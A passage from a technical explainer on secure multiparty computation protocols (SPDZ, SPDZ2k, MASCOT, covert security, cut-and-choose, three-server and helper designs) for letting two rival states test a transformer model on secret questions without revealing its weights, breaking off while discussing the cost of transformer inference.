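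The batch check is slightly weaker. With T opened values, the combined error is a polynomial in e of degree T, which can equal zero for at most T values of e. B's chance of passing the check with altered values is therefore up to (T + 1)/p, where p is the prime. With a 64-bit prime, that is about one in 18 billion for a billion opened values and one in 18 million for a trillion. A large model would involve even more openings, in which case the parties could use a larger prime, check in smaller batches, or draw a separate random multiplier for each value, which reduces the chance to 2/p.

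Some steps in a neural network, such as comparing two values, are easiest to compute on single bits, but B has a one-in-two chance of guessing a one-bit key. The parties can therefore put several tags on each bit, with independent keys. With 40 tags, B's chance of guessing all the keys falls to about one in a trillion, but the tags take up 40 times as much space as the bit. Damgård and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their protocol less efficient for small fields.

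In a 2012 test of SPDZ with three parties on a local network, an online multiplication took 0.05 milliseconds and preparing its triple took about 13 milliseconds, or 260 times as long. Both phases have become faster since. In the online phase, each party does a small constant factor more work than it would need to compute the function without any protection.

### SPDZ2k and why machine learning uses rings

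Private machine learning commonly works modulo a power of two, usually 2^64, which gives a number system called a ring. One reason is that ordinary processors already calculate modulo 2^64, since they drop any digits that do not fit into a 64-bit word. A prime modulus requires an extra reduction after each operation.

Wang and colleagues give another reason, which is that neural networks use fractions. Suppose whole numbers stand in for fractions with two decimal places, so that 1.5 becomes 150 and 2.25 becomes 225. Their product, 33,750, has four decimal places, and the parties have to remove the last two to get 337, or 3.37. They must do this after almost every multiplication, because the numbers would otherwise soon outgrow the modulus. Removing the digits takes only a bit shift modulo a power of two, but modulo a prime it requires a division, which takes more work.

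However, SPDZ's tags do not reliably detect tampering modulo a power of two. The same problem occurs modulo 100. If B adds 50 to an opened value, the correct tag changes by 50α, which is 0 modulo 100 whenever α is even, so B passes the check half the time without changing its tag share. Modulo 2^64, B would add 2^63 and have the same chance of success.

SPDZ2k, a 2018 variant, solves this by calculating the tags modulo a larger number. In the decimal example, the parties would compute modulo 10,000 but treat only the last two digits as the value, and choose α at random from 0 to 99. Adding 50 now changes the correct tag by a multiple of 50 from 0 to 4,950, depending on α, so B again has one chance in 100 of guessing the change.

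In the real protocol, values have k bits, α has s random bits, and the parties compute modulo 2^(k+s). If B adds an error e to a value, it must know αe modulo 2^(k+s) to pass the check. The error e equals 2^v times an odd number, where v is smaller than k because otherwise the error would not change the k bits that hold the value. B can divide out 2^v and the odd number, so knowing αe would give it the last k + s − v bits of α. That is more than s bits, so B would have to guess all of α, which succeeds with probability 1/2^s. When many values are checked in a batch, the probability rises to about s/2^s, or one in 27 billion if s is 40.

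The extra digits can also leak information. If x is a sum of two secrets, the upper digits show whether the sum overflowed, so the parties hide them with a random number before the final check. The larger numbers need more storage, and making the triples takes about twice as much communication as it does in a comparable method modulo a prime.

### Where the triples come from

Damgård and colleagues make triples with homomorphic encryption. Each party chooses its own random shares of a and b, encrypts them and sends the ciphertexts to the other. Both parties add the encrypted shares to get encryptions of a and b, then multiply these to get an encryption of c. Each party holds a share of the decryption key. They add random masks to the encrypted c and decrypt the result together, so that each ends up with a share of c. They obtain the tags in the same way, by multiplying by an encryption of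 α.

The method never multiplies encrypted numbers more than once in a row, so it can use "somewhat" homomorphic encryption, which takes much less computation than fully homomorphic encryption. One encryption holds about 12,000 64-bit numbers. Each party has to prove in zero knowledge that it encrypted properly formed numbers. In the 2012 test, a false proof had about a one in a trillion chance of being accepted. Repeating the proofs squares that probability and at most doubles the time. The joint decryption is not secure against a cheating party, which can add an error to the result, but the tags and the sacrifice catch such errors later.

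The 2012 protocol also assumes that someone has already created the encryption key and divided it between the parties. Two rival states have nobody to do this for them. *Actively Secure Setup for SPDZ* (Rotaru, Smart and colleagues, 2019) gives a protocol that lets the parties generate the shared key themselves, even if some of them cheat.

MASCOT, a later protocol, replaces homomorphic encryption with oblivious transfer. The difficult part of making a triple is multiplying two numbers held by different parties, say A's 12 and B's 5. In binary, 5 has the digits 1, 0 and 1. For each digit, A chooses a random number and offers B two messages. One is the random number, and the other is that number plus 12, 24 or 48, depending on the digit's place. If A's random numbers are 33, 70 and 8, the pairs are (33, 45), (70, 94) and (8, 56). B takes the second message where its digit is 1 and the first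 where it is 0, so it gets 45, 70 and 56. These add up to 171, or 70 modulo 101. A adds up its random numbers and reverses the sign, which gives −111, or 91 modulo 101. The two results, 70 and 91, are shares of 60, which is 12 × 5.

A can cheat by putting a wrong number into the second message of a pair. If B's digit is 0, B never receives that message and the triple is correct, but if the digit is 1, the triple is wrong and fails the sacrifice. A therefore learns the digit by seeing whether the run continues. MASCOT deals with this by using random multipliers to combine several triples into one, so that a few known digits reveal almost nothing about the final triple.

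Pseudorandom correlation generators (PCGs) are a newer method. The parties first run a small protocol that gives each of them a short seed. Each then expands its seed locally into a long list of numbers, and the two lists together form shares of random triples. This removes almost all the communication, but the expansion takes computing time. Producing triples that already have tags remains a problem. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2026), in *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples*, call it the bottleneck of this family of protocols and propose a new method.

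### Malicious security at the semi-honest price?

In the February 2026 preprint *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, Li and Song claim to have removed the extra communication altogether. Their protocol sends 4n field elements (numbers modulo the prime) per multiplication among n parties, the same as the best semi-honest protocol of this type. According to Li and Song, earlier maliciously secure protocols either needed at least 10n or also relied on additively homomorphic encryption.

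The 4n arises because each multiplication opens two numbers, and each opening takes about 2n messages if every party sends its share to one party, which adds up the shares and sends back the sum. For two states, the formulas give 8 numbers against 20, although two parties that simply swap shares would need only 4 in the semi-honest case.

To reduce communication, Li and Song do not tag every intermediate value. The parties check the whole computation afterwards with a recursive procedure whose communication grows more slowly than the number of multiplications. This requires a PCG that supplies, besides triples, shares of two lists of random numbers and of the product of every number in one list with every number in the other. Li and Song argue that this assumption adds no burden, because almost all existing PCGs for triples produce these products as a by-product.

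If the result is correct, it weakens the main excuse for assuming semi-honest parties, at least for traffic. The comparison leaves out the time needed to expand the seeds, and it counts multiplications in a field, whereas machine learning usually uses rings and also needs many comparisons. It is too early to conclude that malicious security adds no overhead for a language model, and the measured overhead for transformers is still much higher than in the semi-honest model.

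A proof of security also applies only to the protocol, and programmers can make mistakes when implementing it. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) examined three open-source implementations, MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO, and found that the MAC check can leak the key when a program runs several computations at the same time. An attacker could then falsify results and in some cases learn private inputs. Two of the three were vulnerable to this attack, and all three had other problems. The paper concludes that no open-source implementation is ready for production use. SPDZ protects A only if A's own program follows the protocol, so A would have to find such mistakes itself. If both states used the same open-source program and B's experts found a leak first, they would have little reason to report it.

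## Covert security: cheating is caught with a set probability

Covert security allows a cheater a substantial chance of escaping notice, such as one in two or one in ten, compared with about one in billions for a party that tampers with a SPDZ run. Accepting these higher odds reduces the cryptography a protocol needs. Aumann and Lindell proposed the idea in 2007 as a middle ground between semi-honest and malicious security. They had in mind parties that would cheat if nobody noticed but would not risk the embarrassment and bad press of exposure. They believed this described many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings.

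A covertly secure protocol has a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that it catches an attempt to cheat. This ε is unrelated to the masked number ε in the multiplication examples. As before, cheating means achieving something that is impossible in the ideal model. If B uses a good software generator when the protocol asks for truly random numbers, it has not cheated, because it gains nothing.

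Despite its name, covert security covers every feasible attacker, including one that does not care about staying hidden, such as a state whose leaders have decided that the other side's secret is worth any scandal. If such a state cheats, the protocol catches it with probability at least ε, but the state may still get the secret. The definition does not address whether the risk of being caught would deter a government.

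### Two simpler definitions that fail

In the 2010 journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell explain why it doesn't work to define covert attackers as those whose messages nobody can tell apart from an honest party's, and to require protection only against them. Suppose two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages, and one of them makes heads come up twice as often as tails. The difference shows over many tosses, but a single head proves nothing. The honest party may also have no practical way to spot the difference, and if the protocol prescribed a fixed test, the cheater would know it and could work around it.

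The definition also gives no protection against an attacker that accepts a small risk of being caught, say one in a million. Such an attacker does not count as covert, because its messages differ detectably from honest ones. It might therefore learn every secret in every run and be caught in only one run in a million.

A second attempt at a definition requires the protocol itself to catch every cheating attacker with probability at least ε. But an attacker that cheats in only 1 run out of 100 can be caught in at most 1 percent of runs, because there is nothing to catch in the other 99. With ε = 1/2, the definition would require the protocol to catch this attacker in 50 percent of runs, which is impossible.

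Aumann and Lindell therefore tie the probability of detection to the probability of cheating. If an attacker's strategy can succeed in cheating with probability p, the protocol must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The protocol must therefore catch the attacker that cheats one time in a hundred in at least 0.5 percent of all runs if ε = 1/2, and in at least 0.9 percent if ε = 0.9.

### Three versions of the guarantee

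Aumann and Lindell turn this idea into three formal definitions of increasing strength. The weakest, the failed-simulation formulation, keeps the ordinary ideal model but allows the simulator to fail sometimes. The condition, apart from a negligible error, is

probability that the honest party reports cheating ≥ ε × Δ

Δ measures how well a test can tell the real run from the ideal one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If B had an attack that always extracted A's weights, Δ would be close to 1. A would then catch B in at least half of the attempts if ε = 1/2, and in at least nine out of ten if ε = 0.9. B could keep the weights even when A caught it.

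The failed-simulation formulation also lets the risk of being caught depend on the victim's secret. A can try the trick that MASCOT guards against, in which it offers B two keys by oblivious transfer, one for each value of the first bit of B's questions, and makes the key for 1 invalid. If the bit is 1, B catches A. If it is 0, the run ends normally and A learns the bit without being accused. A protocol with this flaw can satisfy the formulation even with ε = 1, because B reports cheating whenever the real run differs from the ideal one.

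The explicit-cheat formulation changes the ideal model so that the attacker must decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. The attacker may send the trusted third party the instruction "cheat" in place of its input. The third party then gives the attacker the honest party's input and, with probability ε, tells the honest party who cheated. Otherwise the cheating goes unnoticed, and the attacker may also choose the honest party's output.

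The only difference in the strong explicit-cheat formulation is that the attacker must escape detection to get the honest party's input. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker rule to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. The table shows what happens in the ideal model if B decides to cheat in a single run.

| Formulation | ε | B gets A's weights | A catches B | B can choose A's copy of the score |
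|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cheat | 1/2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Explicit cheat | 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Strong explicit cheat | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong explicit cheat | 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The same figures apply if A cheats to get B's questions. Under the explicit-cheat formulation, a protocol could even instruct A to send B the weights after catching B cheating. Aumann and Lindell use a protocol of this kind to prove that the strong formulation is stronger. For a state with valuable weights, only the strong formulation makes much sense. Even then, at ε = 0.9, a determined B would have a one in ten chance of getting the weights, and it would need to succeed only once.

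According to Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, protocol designers use only the strong formulation, and "covert security" now usually means this version. The paper also extends it to attackers who choose their victims during the run or afterwards, whereas Aumann and Lindell assume the corrupt parties are fixed from the start. The extension would apply to an intruder who breaks into A's machine after the test and finds its stored messages and random numbers.

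### False accusations and the other two models

A covert protocol must also be detection accurate, meaning that an honest party never reports another honest party as a cheater, except with negligible probability. Without this requirement, a state that had cheated could blame a fault in the protocol. With more than two parties, all the honest ones must also name the same cheater, since otherwise they could not agree on a punishment. Detection accuracy covers only what A's correctly working software reports, so A's government could still lie about the result. To verify an accusation, outsiders would need a certificate of cheating that they can check themselves.

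Detection accuracy also helps show that covert security implies semi-honest security. A semi-honest party follows the protocol, so nobody reports it for cheating, and the left side of the inequality above is practically zero. If ε is not negligible, Δ must also be practically zero, so the real run is indistinguishable from the ideal one. If ε were 0, the inequality would always hold and the definition would give no security guarantee. Strictly speaking, the result applies to semi-honest parties that may change their input before the run starts.

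Malicious security in turn implies covert security for every value of ε and in all three formulations, because the simulator for a maliciously secure protocol always succeeds and so never needs the instruction to cheat. The strong formulation is also equivalent to malicious security when 1 − ε is negligible, provided that "B cheated" counts as an abort. The explicit-cheat formulation is not equivalent even at ε = 1, because A would catch B every time but B would still have the weights.

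### Cut-and-choose

Aumann and Lindell meet the strong formulation with garbled circuits. A garbled circuit is an encrypted version of a computation made of logic gates. Each wire has two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and each gate is a shuffled table of four encrypted keys. A party with one key for each input wire can decrypt the gates in turn to get the result, without learning which bits the intermediate keys stand for.

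Suppose A builds the circuit and B evaluates it. B gets the keys for its questions by oblivious transfer, and A sends the keys for its weights directly. The circuit gives B its score and produces a masked copy for A, with a MAC under a key only A knows, so B can pass the copy on but cannot read it or change it undetected. In the semi-honest version, A could garble the wrong circuit, as in the attack on ABY and Delphi. That circuit could put part of B's questions where A's masked score should be, and B would send them to A.

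To catch this, Aumann and Lindell use a technique called cut-and-choose.

1. By oblivious transfer, B gets the keys for its questions in each of ℓ circuits that A is going to build.
2. A sends the ℓ garbled circuits, each made with fresh random numbers, and commits to the keys for its own input.
3. B picks one circuit at random and asks A to open all the others.
4. A reveals the keys to those circuits. B decrypts them and checks that they compute the agreed function and that the keys match the ones from the first two steps. If anything is wrong, or if A does not reply, B reports that A cheated.
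5. For the remaining circuit, A opens its commitments to the keys that represent its weights. B evaluates this circuit.

B learns nothing about A's weights from the opened circuits, since the weights enter the computation only in the last step. If A rigs one circuit, A succeeds only if B leaves that circuit closed, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. If A rigs two, B always opens at least one of them and catches A.

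A dishonest builder might give a circuit two sets of keys, one that produces the agreed function and another that produces a false one. It could then reveal the good keys if B opened the circuit and use the bad ones if B evaluated it. The commitments prevent this by making A fix its keys before it knows which circuit B will leave closed. Aumann and Lindell report that simple uses of cut-and-choose do not meet their definition and that the version in Fairplay, a 2004 system, is open to actual attacks.

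A could still use the invalid key from the earlier example to learn a bit of B's questions. B therefore splits each bit into m random bits whose sum is odd if the original bit is 1 and even if it is 0. B gets a key for each through a separate oblivious transfer, and the circuit recombines them. Any m − 1 of these bits are completely random, so if A spoils keys for fewer than m, B's chance of receiving a bad key does not depend on its question. If A spoils keys for all m, B avoids every bad key with probability at most 1/2^(m−1).

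B can prove that a key is bad only if it has received that key and has also opened the circuit to which it belongs. The deterrence factor is therefore the product of two probabilities:

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ = m = 3, this gives 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ℓ = m = 10, it gives 9/10 × 511/512, or about 0.898. Other combinations of ℓ and m can reach similar values with different amounts of work. The last column of the table assumes that B has 1,000 questions of 500 characters each, or 4 million bits.

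| Circuits (ℓ) | Bits per input bit (m) | ε | Oblivious transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | just under 0.5 | 512 million |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 million |
| 10 | 10 | 0.898 | 40 million |
| 25 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 million |

The first row is the 2007 version of the protocol, which needed as many transfers per input bit as its keys have bits, here 128. Adding a third circuit reduces this to three transfers per input bit at the same ε. The oblivious transfers must also have a deterrence factor of at least ε. With Aumann and Lindell's method, each one takes about five times as much computation at ε = 0.9 as at ε = 1/2.

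Three circuits were very few by the standards of the time. Aumann and Lindell compare their protocol with a maliciously secure one from 2007, whose traffic grew in proportion to a parameter that had to be at least 680, although its designers conjectured that 160 would be enough. But under cut-and-choose, a cheater's odds shrink only slowly with the number of circuits. A would have to send a million circuits to reduce its chance of slipping a rigged one past B to one in a million.

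The protocol's risk also falls mostly on the evaluator. Aumann and Lindell note that using a maliciously secure oblivious transfer would make the protocol maliciously secure against a cheating evaluator. If A builds the circuits, its weights would then be fully protected, and only B's questions and the correctness of the score would depend on ε. This arrangement seems better because B can replace stolen questions, but A cannot make stolen weights secret again.

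### What if a machine crashes?

In the fourth step, B treats silence as cheating. Otherwise, A could rig a circuit and stop responding whenever B asked to open it. B would never catch A, and A would still succeed with probability 1/ℓ.

Aumann and Lindell think honest parties can tolerate this rule. Each party can save its input, random numbers and all incoming messages to disk before it sends anything, so that after a crash it can restart and continue from the same point. They consider a crash that destroys the disk at the critical moment highly suspicious. Between two rival states, however, a server-room fire could lead to a formal accusation even though B could not tell whether A had set the fire.

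They therefore also define a stricter requirement, non-halting detection accuracy, under which an honest party that stops early never counts as a cheater. To meet it, A prepares ℓ packages, each containing the openings of all circuits but one, along with A's input keys for the circuit left out. B obtains one package at random by oblivious transfer, and A does not learn which, so a cheating A must decide whether to stop without knowing if B will open the rigged circuit. If A stops, it gains nothing, and if it continues, B gets the evidence with probability 1 − 1/ℓ. This requires malicious security for all the oblivious transfers. A protocol published in 2008 made such transfers fairly efficient, so two states would have little reason to accept the version that can treat a crash as cheating.

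### Turning semi-honest protocols into covert ones

Cut-and-choose works only if the parties open the test copies after it is too late to tamper with the remaining copy, but before any secret input has entered a copy that will be opened. Many protocols, unlike garbled circuits, have no such moment. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, gives two compilers, which are general methods for converting a semi-honest protocol into a covert one without changing its inner workings.

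The first compiler is for protocols without private inputs, such as those that produce Beaver triples. The two states run the semi-honest protocol k times. In each copy, a state's random numbers combine a secret part that it chose and a part that the other state supplied, so neither can choose its own in a harmful way. Each state has also obtained the other's secret part for some of the copies by oblivious transfer, which hides from the other state which copies these are. Since there are no inputs, the random numbers determine every message, so each state can work out what the other should have sent in those copies and compare it with what arrived. Revealing the random numbers is safe because the states discard the checked copies.

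Each state must check fewer than half of the copies, so that at least one is left that neither has checked. With k copies, this gives a deterrence factor ε of 1/2 − 1/k. With ten copies, each state checks four, and ε is 0.4. Adding copies brings ε closer to 1/2, but ε never reaches it, so two states that wanted 0.9 would need another method.

The second compiler can handle private inputs. A splits its weights into m pieces and gives each piece to an imaginary party that it simulates. B does the same with its questions, and the 2m imaginary parties run a semi-honest protocol. Each state secretly receives the pieces and random numbers of t of the other's imaginary parties, so it can check all their messages. These pieces reveal nothing about the whole as long as t is smaller than m. A state that cheats must do so through at least one of its imaginary parties, and the other state catches it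 with probability t/m. This probability is 1/2 when t = 1 and m = 2, and 0.9 when t = 9 and m = 10.

The imaginary parties compute the score in shares and reveal it only at the end, because some semi-honest protocols reveal their output bit by bit, which would let a cheater see the first bits of the score before deciding whether to interfere. The compiler also needs a setup phase to distribute keys and random numbers, and it uses the first compiler for this phase. A cheater could attack the setup instead, so the overall deterrence factor presumably stays below one half, however many imaginary parties the states check, unless they carry out the setup with malicious security.

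### Covert SPDZ

For several years, covert security was the practical way to run SPDZ, because researchers considered the zero-knowledge proofs in its preprocessing phase too slow. Damgard, Keller and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing AES via an Actively/Covertly Secure Dishonest-Majority MPC Protocol*, tested SPDZ on AES, a widely used cipher and standard benchmark, and found that lowering the security to covert made it much faster. The 2013 version of SPDZ also had a covertly secure preprocessing phase, based on cut-and-choose. Its designers also proposed a maliciously secure alternative, but it needed too much memory to implement.

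Only the preprocessing was covert, while the online phase kept its MACs and its malicious security. This division suits A and B well, because if A catches B cheating during preprocessing, A has not yet entered its weights and loses nothing. Undetected cheating would be much worse, because the definition then allows B to choose what A receives from the preprocessing, including A's shares of the triples and of α. B could use these to unmask the weights when A enters them and to forge tags on any value. The tags would then give A no protection, so by cheating in preprocessing B would have a 1 − ε chance of compromising the entire computation that follows.

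Faster protocols have since removed most of the reason to accept this risk. *Overdrive* (Keller, Pastro and Rotaru, 2017) reports that the maliciously secure MASCOT was about a hundred times faster than the 2013 implementation. The paper's own protocol, which returned to homomorphic encryption, was six times faster than MASCOT for two parties on a local network and 20 times faster over a long-distance connection.

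The software framework MP-SPDZ still includes two covert protocols, CowGear and ChaiGear, that work without an honest majority. But the protocol list in its *Getting Started* has no covert option for arithmetic modulo a power of two, which private machine learning commonly uses. For that arithmetic, it lists a semi-honest protocol and the maliciously secure SPDZ2k.

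## How many parties may be corrupt, and whether a third state can help

The three security models cover only how a corrupt party may behave. Wang and colleagues treat the number of corrupt parties as a second dimension of security, which a label such as "malicious security" can hide. A protocol for an honest majority keeps its guarantee only while fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, while one for a dishonest majority keeps it even if all but one are corrupt.

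The table gives an example of each combination. PUMA (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) both run transformers on three servers, at most one of which may be corrupt.

| Behaviour of a corrupt party | Honest majority | Dishonest majority |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | PUMA, ShareSat | EncFormer |
| Covert | possible but little used | Aumann and Lindell's garbled circuits |
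| Malicious | Mosformer | SPDZ |

Covert protocols with an honest majority are in little demand because malicious security needs much less computation and communication there than it does between two parties. Mosformer is safer than EncFormer in one respect and less safe in another. It withstands any message that one server might send, but two of its servers can read everything by pooling their data, even if both followed the protocol exactly. A single false message can break EncFormer's security, but no outsider ever holds data that could reveal the secrets.

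### Why one state can keep the score to itself

If one of two states is corrupt, there is no honest majority, which rules out two guarantees that states would want in a treaty. Fairness means that either all parties learn the output or none do. Guaranteed output means that the honest parties get the output whatever the others do. With an honest majority, the remaining parties can hold enough shares to finish if one drops out, but with only two states, neither can finish without the other.

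The impossibility of fairness is less obvious. It goes back to *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty* (Cleve, 1986), which studied two parties that toss a coin by exchanging messages. At every point in the run, each party has a fallback, the result it would announce if the other stopped sending. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent and match only by chance. At the end, the fallbacks match because both parties have the result. At some point in between, one party must know more about the result than the other.

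A cheater can exploit that moment by running the honest program until then and checking its own fallback. If it likes the value, it sends one more message and stops. Otherwise, it stops at once. The other party then has to announce its own fallback, which now leans towards the cheater's choice. Cleve's proof shows that if honest parties always agree on the result, some cheater in a protocol with r rounds can shift the probability of heads or tails by at least 1/(8r + 2). With 100 rounds, the cheater can raise the probability of one outcome from 50 percent to at least 50.12 percent. Adding rounds reduces the bias only slowly.

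Suppose a fair protocol existed for every function. Two parties could each enter a random bit and learn whether the bits were equal. If a cheater stopped the run, fairness would ensure that it had not seen the result, and the other party could toss its own coin. This would produce an unbiased coin, which contradicts Cleve's result. Alon, Cohen and colleagues, in *On the power of an honest majority in three-party computation without broadcast*, credit Cleve with showing that full security, including fairness and guaranteed output, is impossible in general without an honest majority. Fair two-party protocols exist for some functions with few possible inputs, but a model with billions of weights has far more possible values than those functions allow.

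Therefore, no protocol between A and B alone can remove the weakness seen in SPDZ, where one state can stop the run after reading the score. Suppose a treaty allows B ten tests of 100 new questions each, and A's model answers half of such questions correctly. B reads each score first and stops the run unless the score is 58 or higher. The chance that at least one of the ten runs reaches 58 is about one in two. Every completed test would then overstate the model's ability, and the stopped ones might look like network failures. A could do the same to keep only low scores. *Asterisk* (Karmakar, Koti and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for private stock exchanges, where a trader could abort repeatedly until it liked the outcome.

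The states could reveal the score one binary digit at a time, taking turns, so that neither is ever more than one digit ahead. However, the first digit of a score between 0 and 1,000 shows whether the score is above 511, which may be all a state wants to know before it stops taking part.

### A third server

If a third state, C, also runs a server, the states can have an honest majority. PUMA and Mosformer both split each secret into three shares and give each server two of them. For example, A's weight 7 could become 52, 30 and 25, which add up to 7 modulo 100, and B's input 6 could become 81, 5 and 20.

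| Server | Shares of 7 | Shares of 6 | Share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 30 | 81, 5 | 2 |
| B | 30, 25 | 5, 20 | 75 |
| C | 25, 52 | 20, 81 | 65 |

Each server lacks one share of each secret, so it learns nothing alone. The product of the two secrets is the sum of nine products of shares, and some server holds both factors of each. A, for instance, computes 52 × 81 + 30 × 81 + 52 × 5 = 6,902, or 2 modulo 100. The last column adds up to 142, or 42 modulo 100. The servers need no Beaver triples. Each one masks its result and sends it to one neighbour, so that every server holds two shares of the product.

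Mosformer must also handle a server that sends false numbers. In a comparison, for example, one server prepares keys for the other two, which check that the keys are well formed before using them. The servers do this three times, each preparing the keys once. At least one of the three pairs contains no cheater, and a MAC check at the end exposes any errors the cheater introduced.

C could not read the weights or the questions by itself in either system. In PUMA, which is only semi-honest, C could change its messages and falsify the score. In Mosformer, the other servers would notice and stop. Any single server can still stop a Mosformer run, because the system guarantees security only with abort. A third server therefore makes fairness possible but does not guarantee it. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that parties with a broadcast channel, which ensures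 that everyone receives the same message, can compute any function if fewer than half of them are malicious.

If C colludes with B, the protection fails, because C holds the 52, the only number B lacks to work out A's weight. The servers share Mosformer's MAC key in the same way, so B and C would also know the key and could forge any tag. In SPDZ, A's secrets are safe as long as A is honest. With three servers, A must also trust B and C not to collude.

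### A dealer

C could have a smaller role and only supply random numbers. In SHAFT, a two-server system for transformers, Kei and Chow (2025) let a semi-honest service provider, or dealer, prepare the Beaver triples. The dealer takes no part in the online phase. They use one only for simplicity, since the servers could make the triples themselves. SIGMA, also for transformers, needs a dealer for a different kind of random data. The dealer splits functions such as comparisons into two keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key to a masked input and gets a share of the answer.

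For two parties to multiply 7 and 6, a dealer would choose a = 12, b = 35 and c = 20 and send A and B their shares. It never sees the masked values, so it learns nothing about the inputs, but it could still change the result. If it distributed shares of 21 instead of 20 for c, the product would come out as 43. A dealer that knew which triple the last multiplication used could therefore add points to the score without seeing it. SPDZ's sacrifice step would catch this, but SHAFT assumes that the dealer is semi-honest.

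The dealer and B could together read everything. During the run, B learns that ε = 95, which is A's weight minus a. If the dealer tells B that a is 12, B adds the two numbers and gets 107, which is 7 modulo 100. SIGMA has the same weakness, because the dealer knows the number that masks each input.

### A helper that also releases the result

Karmakar and colleagues give the third party a larger role to achieve fairness. It must be semi-honest and must not collude with anyone, but all the other parties except one may be malicious. With A and B as the other parties, a run works roughly as follows.

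1. The helper chooses the MAC key and a random mask for every value in the computation, and gives A and B shares of them.
2. Each state masks its inputs and sends them through the helper. It also adds a random number that A and B know and the helper does not, since the helper knows the masks.
3. A and B compute on the masked values and check the tags.
4. If the check succeeds, the helper sends both states the mask of the score.

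If the score is 42 and its mask is 61, both states hold 3 at the end of the computation. Neither can recover the score until the helper sends 61, so B cannot look at the score and then stop A from getting it. The helper never sees the 3.

A and B do not check the numbers that the helper supplies, which is one reason the preparation requires so little communication. A dishonest helper could therefore send 61 to A and 51 to B, and B would get a score of 52. It could also send the mask to only one of them. In *Assisted MPC*, Muth and Katzenbeisser (2022) study a helper that may be malicious with some probability. According to Karmakar and colleagues, that protocol offers only security with abort.

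A cheating state is also most dangerous when it colludes with the helper, because the helper knows every mask and the MAC key. In Asterisk, the helper shares a short secret key with each state, and the two of them expand it into the masks for that state's inputs. These keys are usually 128 bits long, so the helper could read A's key to B over the telephone. B could then remove the masks from all of A's weights.

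Fairness can fail even if the helper is semi-honest. Karmakar and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee fairness for every function if the cheating party may send the helper everything it has seen. Their proof resembles Cleve's. In some round, one state and the helper together must know more about the result than the other state does, and the first state can cheat by stopping there.

### Who could be the third party

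For commercial settings, Dong and colleagues suggest placing PUMA's three servers with different cloud vendors, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and consider it reasonable to assume that big vendors will not collude. All three companies are American, so a rival of the United States would probably count them as one party. Karmakar and colleagues suggest the US Securities and Exchange Commission as the helper for private stock exchanges, but no authority has similar power over two rival states.

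The neutrality of a third state, C, does not show who controls its server. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that Crypto AG, a Swiss company that had sold cipher machines to governments around the world, had secretly belonged to the CIA and West German intelligence. B could also hack C, and if it copied C's shares or keys, the effect on A would be the same as if C had colluded with B. C would therefore have to protect its server against both A's and B's intelligence services, which few small countries could do with confidence.

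An international body could station engineers from both sides at the server. They might notice a visitor copying a disk, but probably not malware. International staff can also be loyal to their home governments. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

If C is B's ally, A has to assume that B will get C's data, so A gains nothing by including C. Letting each state bring an ally does not restore an honest majority either. Cleve extended the coin-tossing result to any number of parties by dividing them into two halves and treating each half as one party, so two blocs of equal size are no better off than two states.

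More neutral parties would help somewhat. With A, B and five neutral states, an honest-majority protocol can withstand three corrupt parties out of seven, so B would have to win over or hack three of the five neutral states to break it. But any four parties other than A could reconstruct A's weights. A state that considers its weights a military secret might prefer a protocol that protects them even if every other party is corrupt.

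None of the safeguards described so far would detect collusion. A MAC check finds changed numbers, but colluding parties can send exactly the messages that the protocol prescribes and exchange their shares or keys separately. Even a deterrence factor of ε = 0.99 would not help, because it applies only to cheating by parties within the assumed corruption threshold, and two colluding servers out of three exceed that threshold. The parties could also collude years later, if B had stored the masked values and the dealer or helper had kept its records.

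A and B cannot detect collusion, but they could limit what it would yield. They could run SPDZ between themselves and use C only to release the score. A and B would each enter a secret random number, and the protocol would compute one copy of the score masked with A's number and another masked with B's. Each copy would carry a MAC under a key known only to its recipient. A and B would send their shares of both copies to C, which would check SPDZ's tags and then send each state its copy. C could not read the copies or alter them undetected. If B withheld its shares, neither state would get a score. If B and C colluded, B could learn the score and keep it from A, but A's weights would still have the full protection of SPDZ. This design would have all the overhead of a two-party malicious protocol, and either state could still prevent the test from finishing.

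## What each security model costs for transformer inference

Whether any of these protocols would be practical for two states depends on the model they want to test. Transformers alternate between multiplying large matrices, which MPC does efficiently, and applying a few nonlinear functions to the results, which it does inefficiently.

### Cheap matrix products, expensive comparisons

According to *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), BERT-base, the version of BERT that researchers usually test, has 110 million weights in 12 layers. It needs about 22 billion arithmetic operations for a text of 128 tokens, nearly all of them in matrix products. One product in each layer, for example, multiplies a 128 × 3,072 matrix of intermediate values by a 3,072 × 768 matrix of weights, which takes 302 million multiplications. With a separate Beaver triple for each multiplication, the parties would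 have to open 604 million masked numbers. They can instead prepare one triple of whole matrices, two random ones and their product, and open each entry of the two masked matrices only once, or 2.8 million numbers in all.

Three servers with an honest majority send even less data. Each server multiplies and adds its own shares, then sends its neighbour one number for each of the 98,304 entries in the result. Removing the surplus decimal places afterwards adds some traffic, but the number of multiplications hardly affects the total.

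Between the matrix products, a transformer applies three other functions. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Softmax turns a row of numbers x₁, x₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / (e^(x₁ − m) + e^(x₂ − m) + …)

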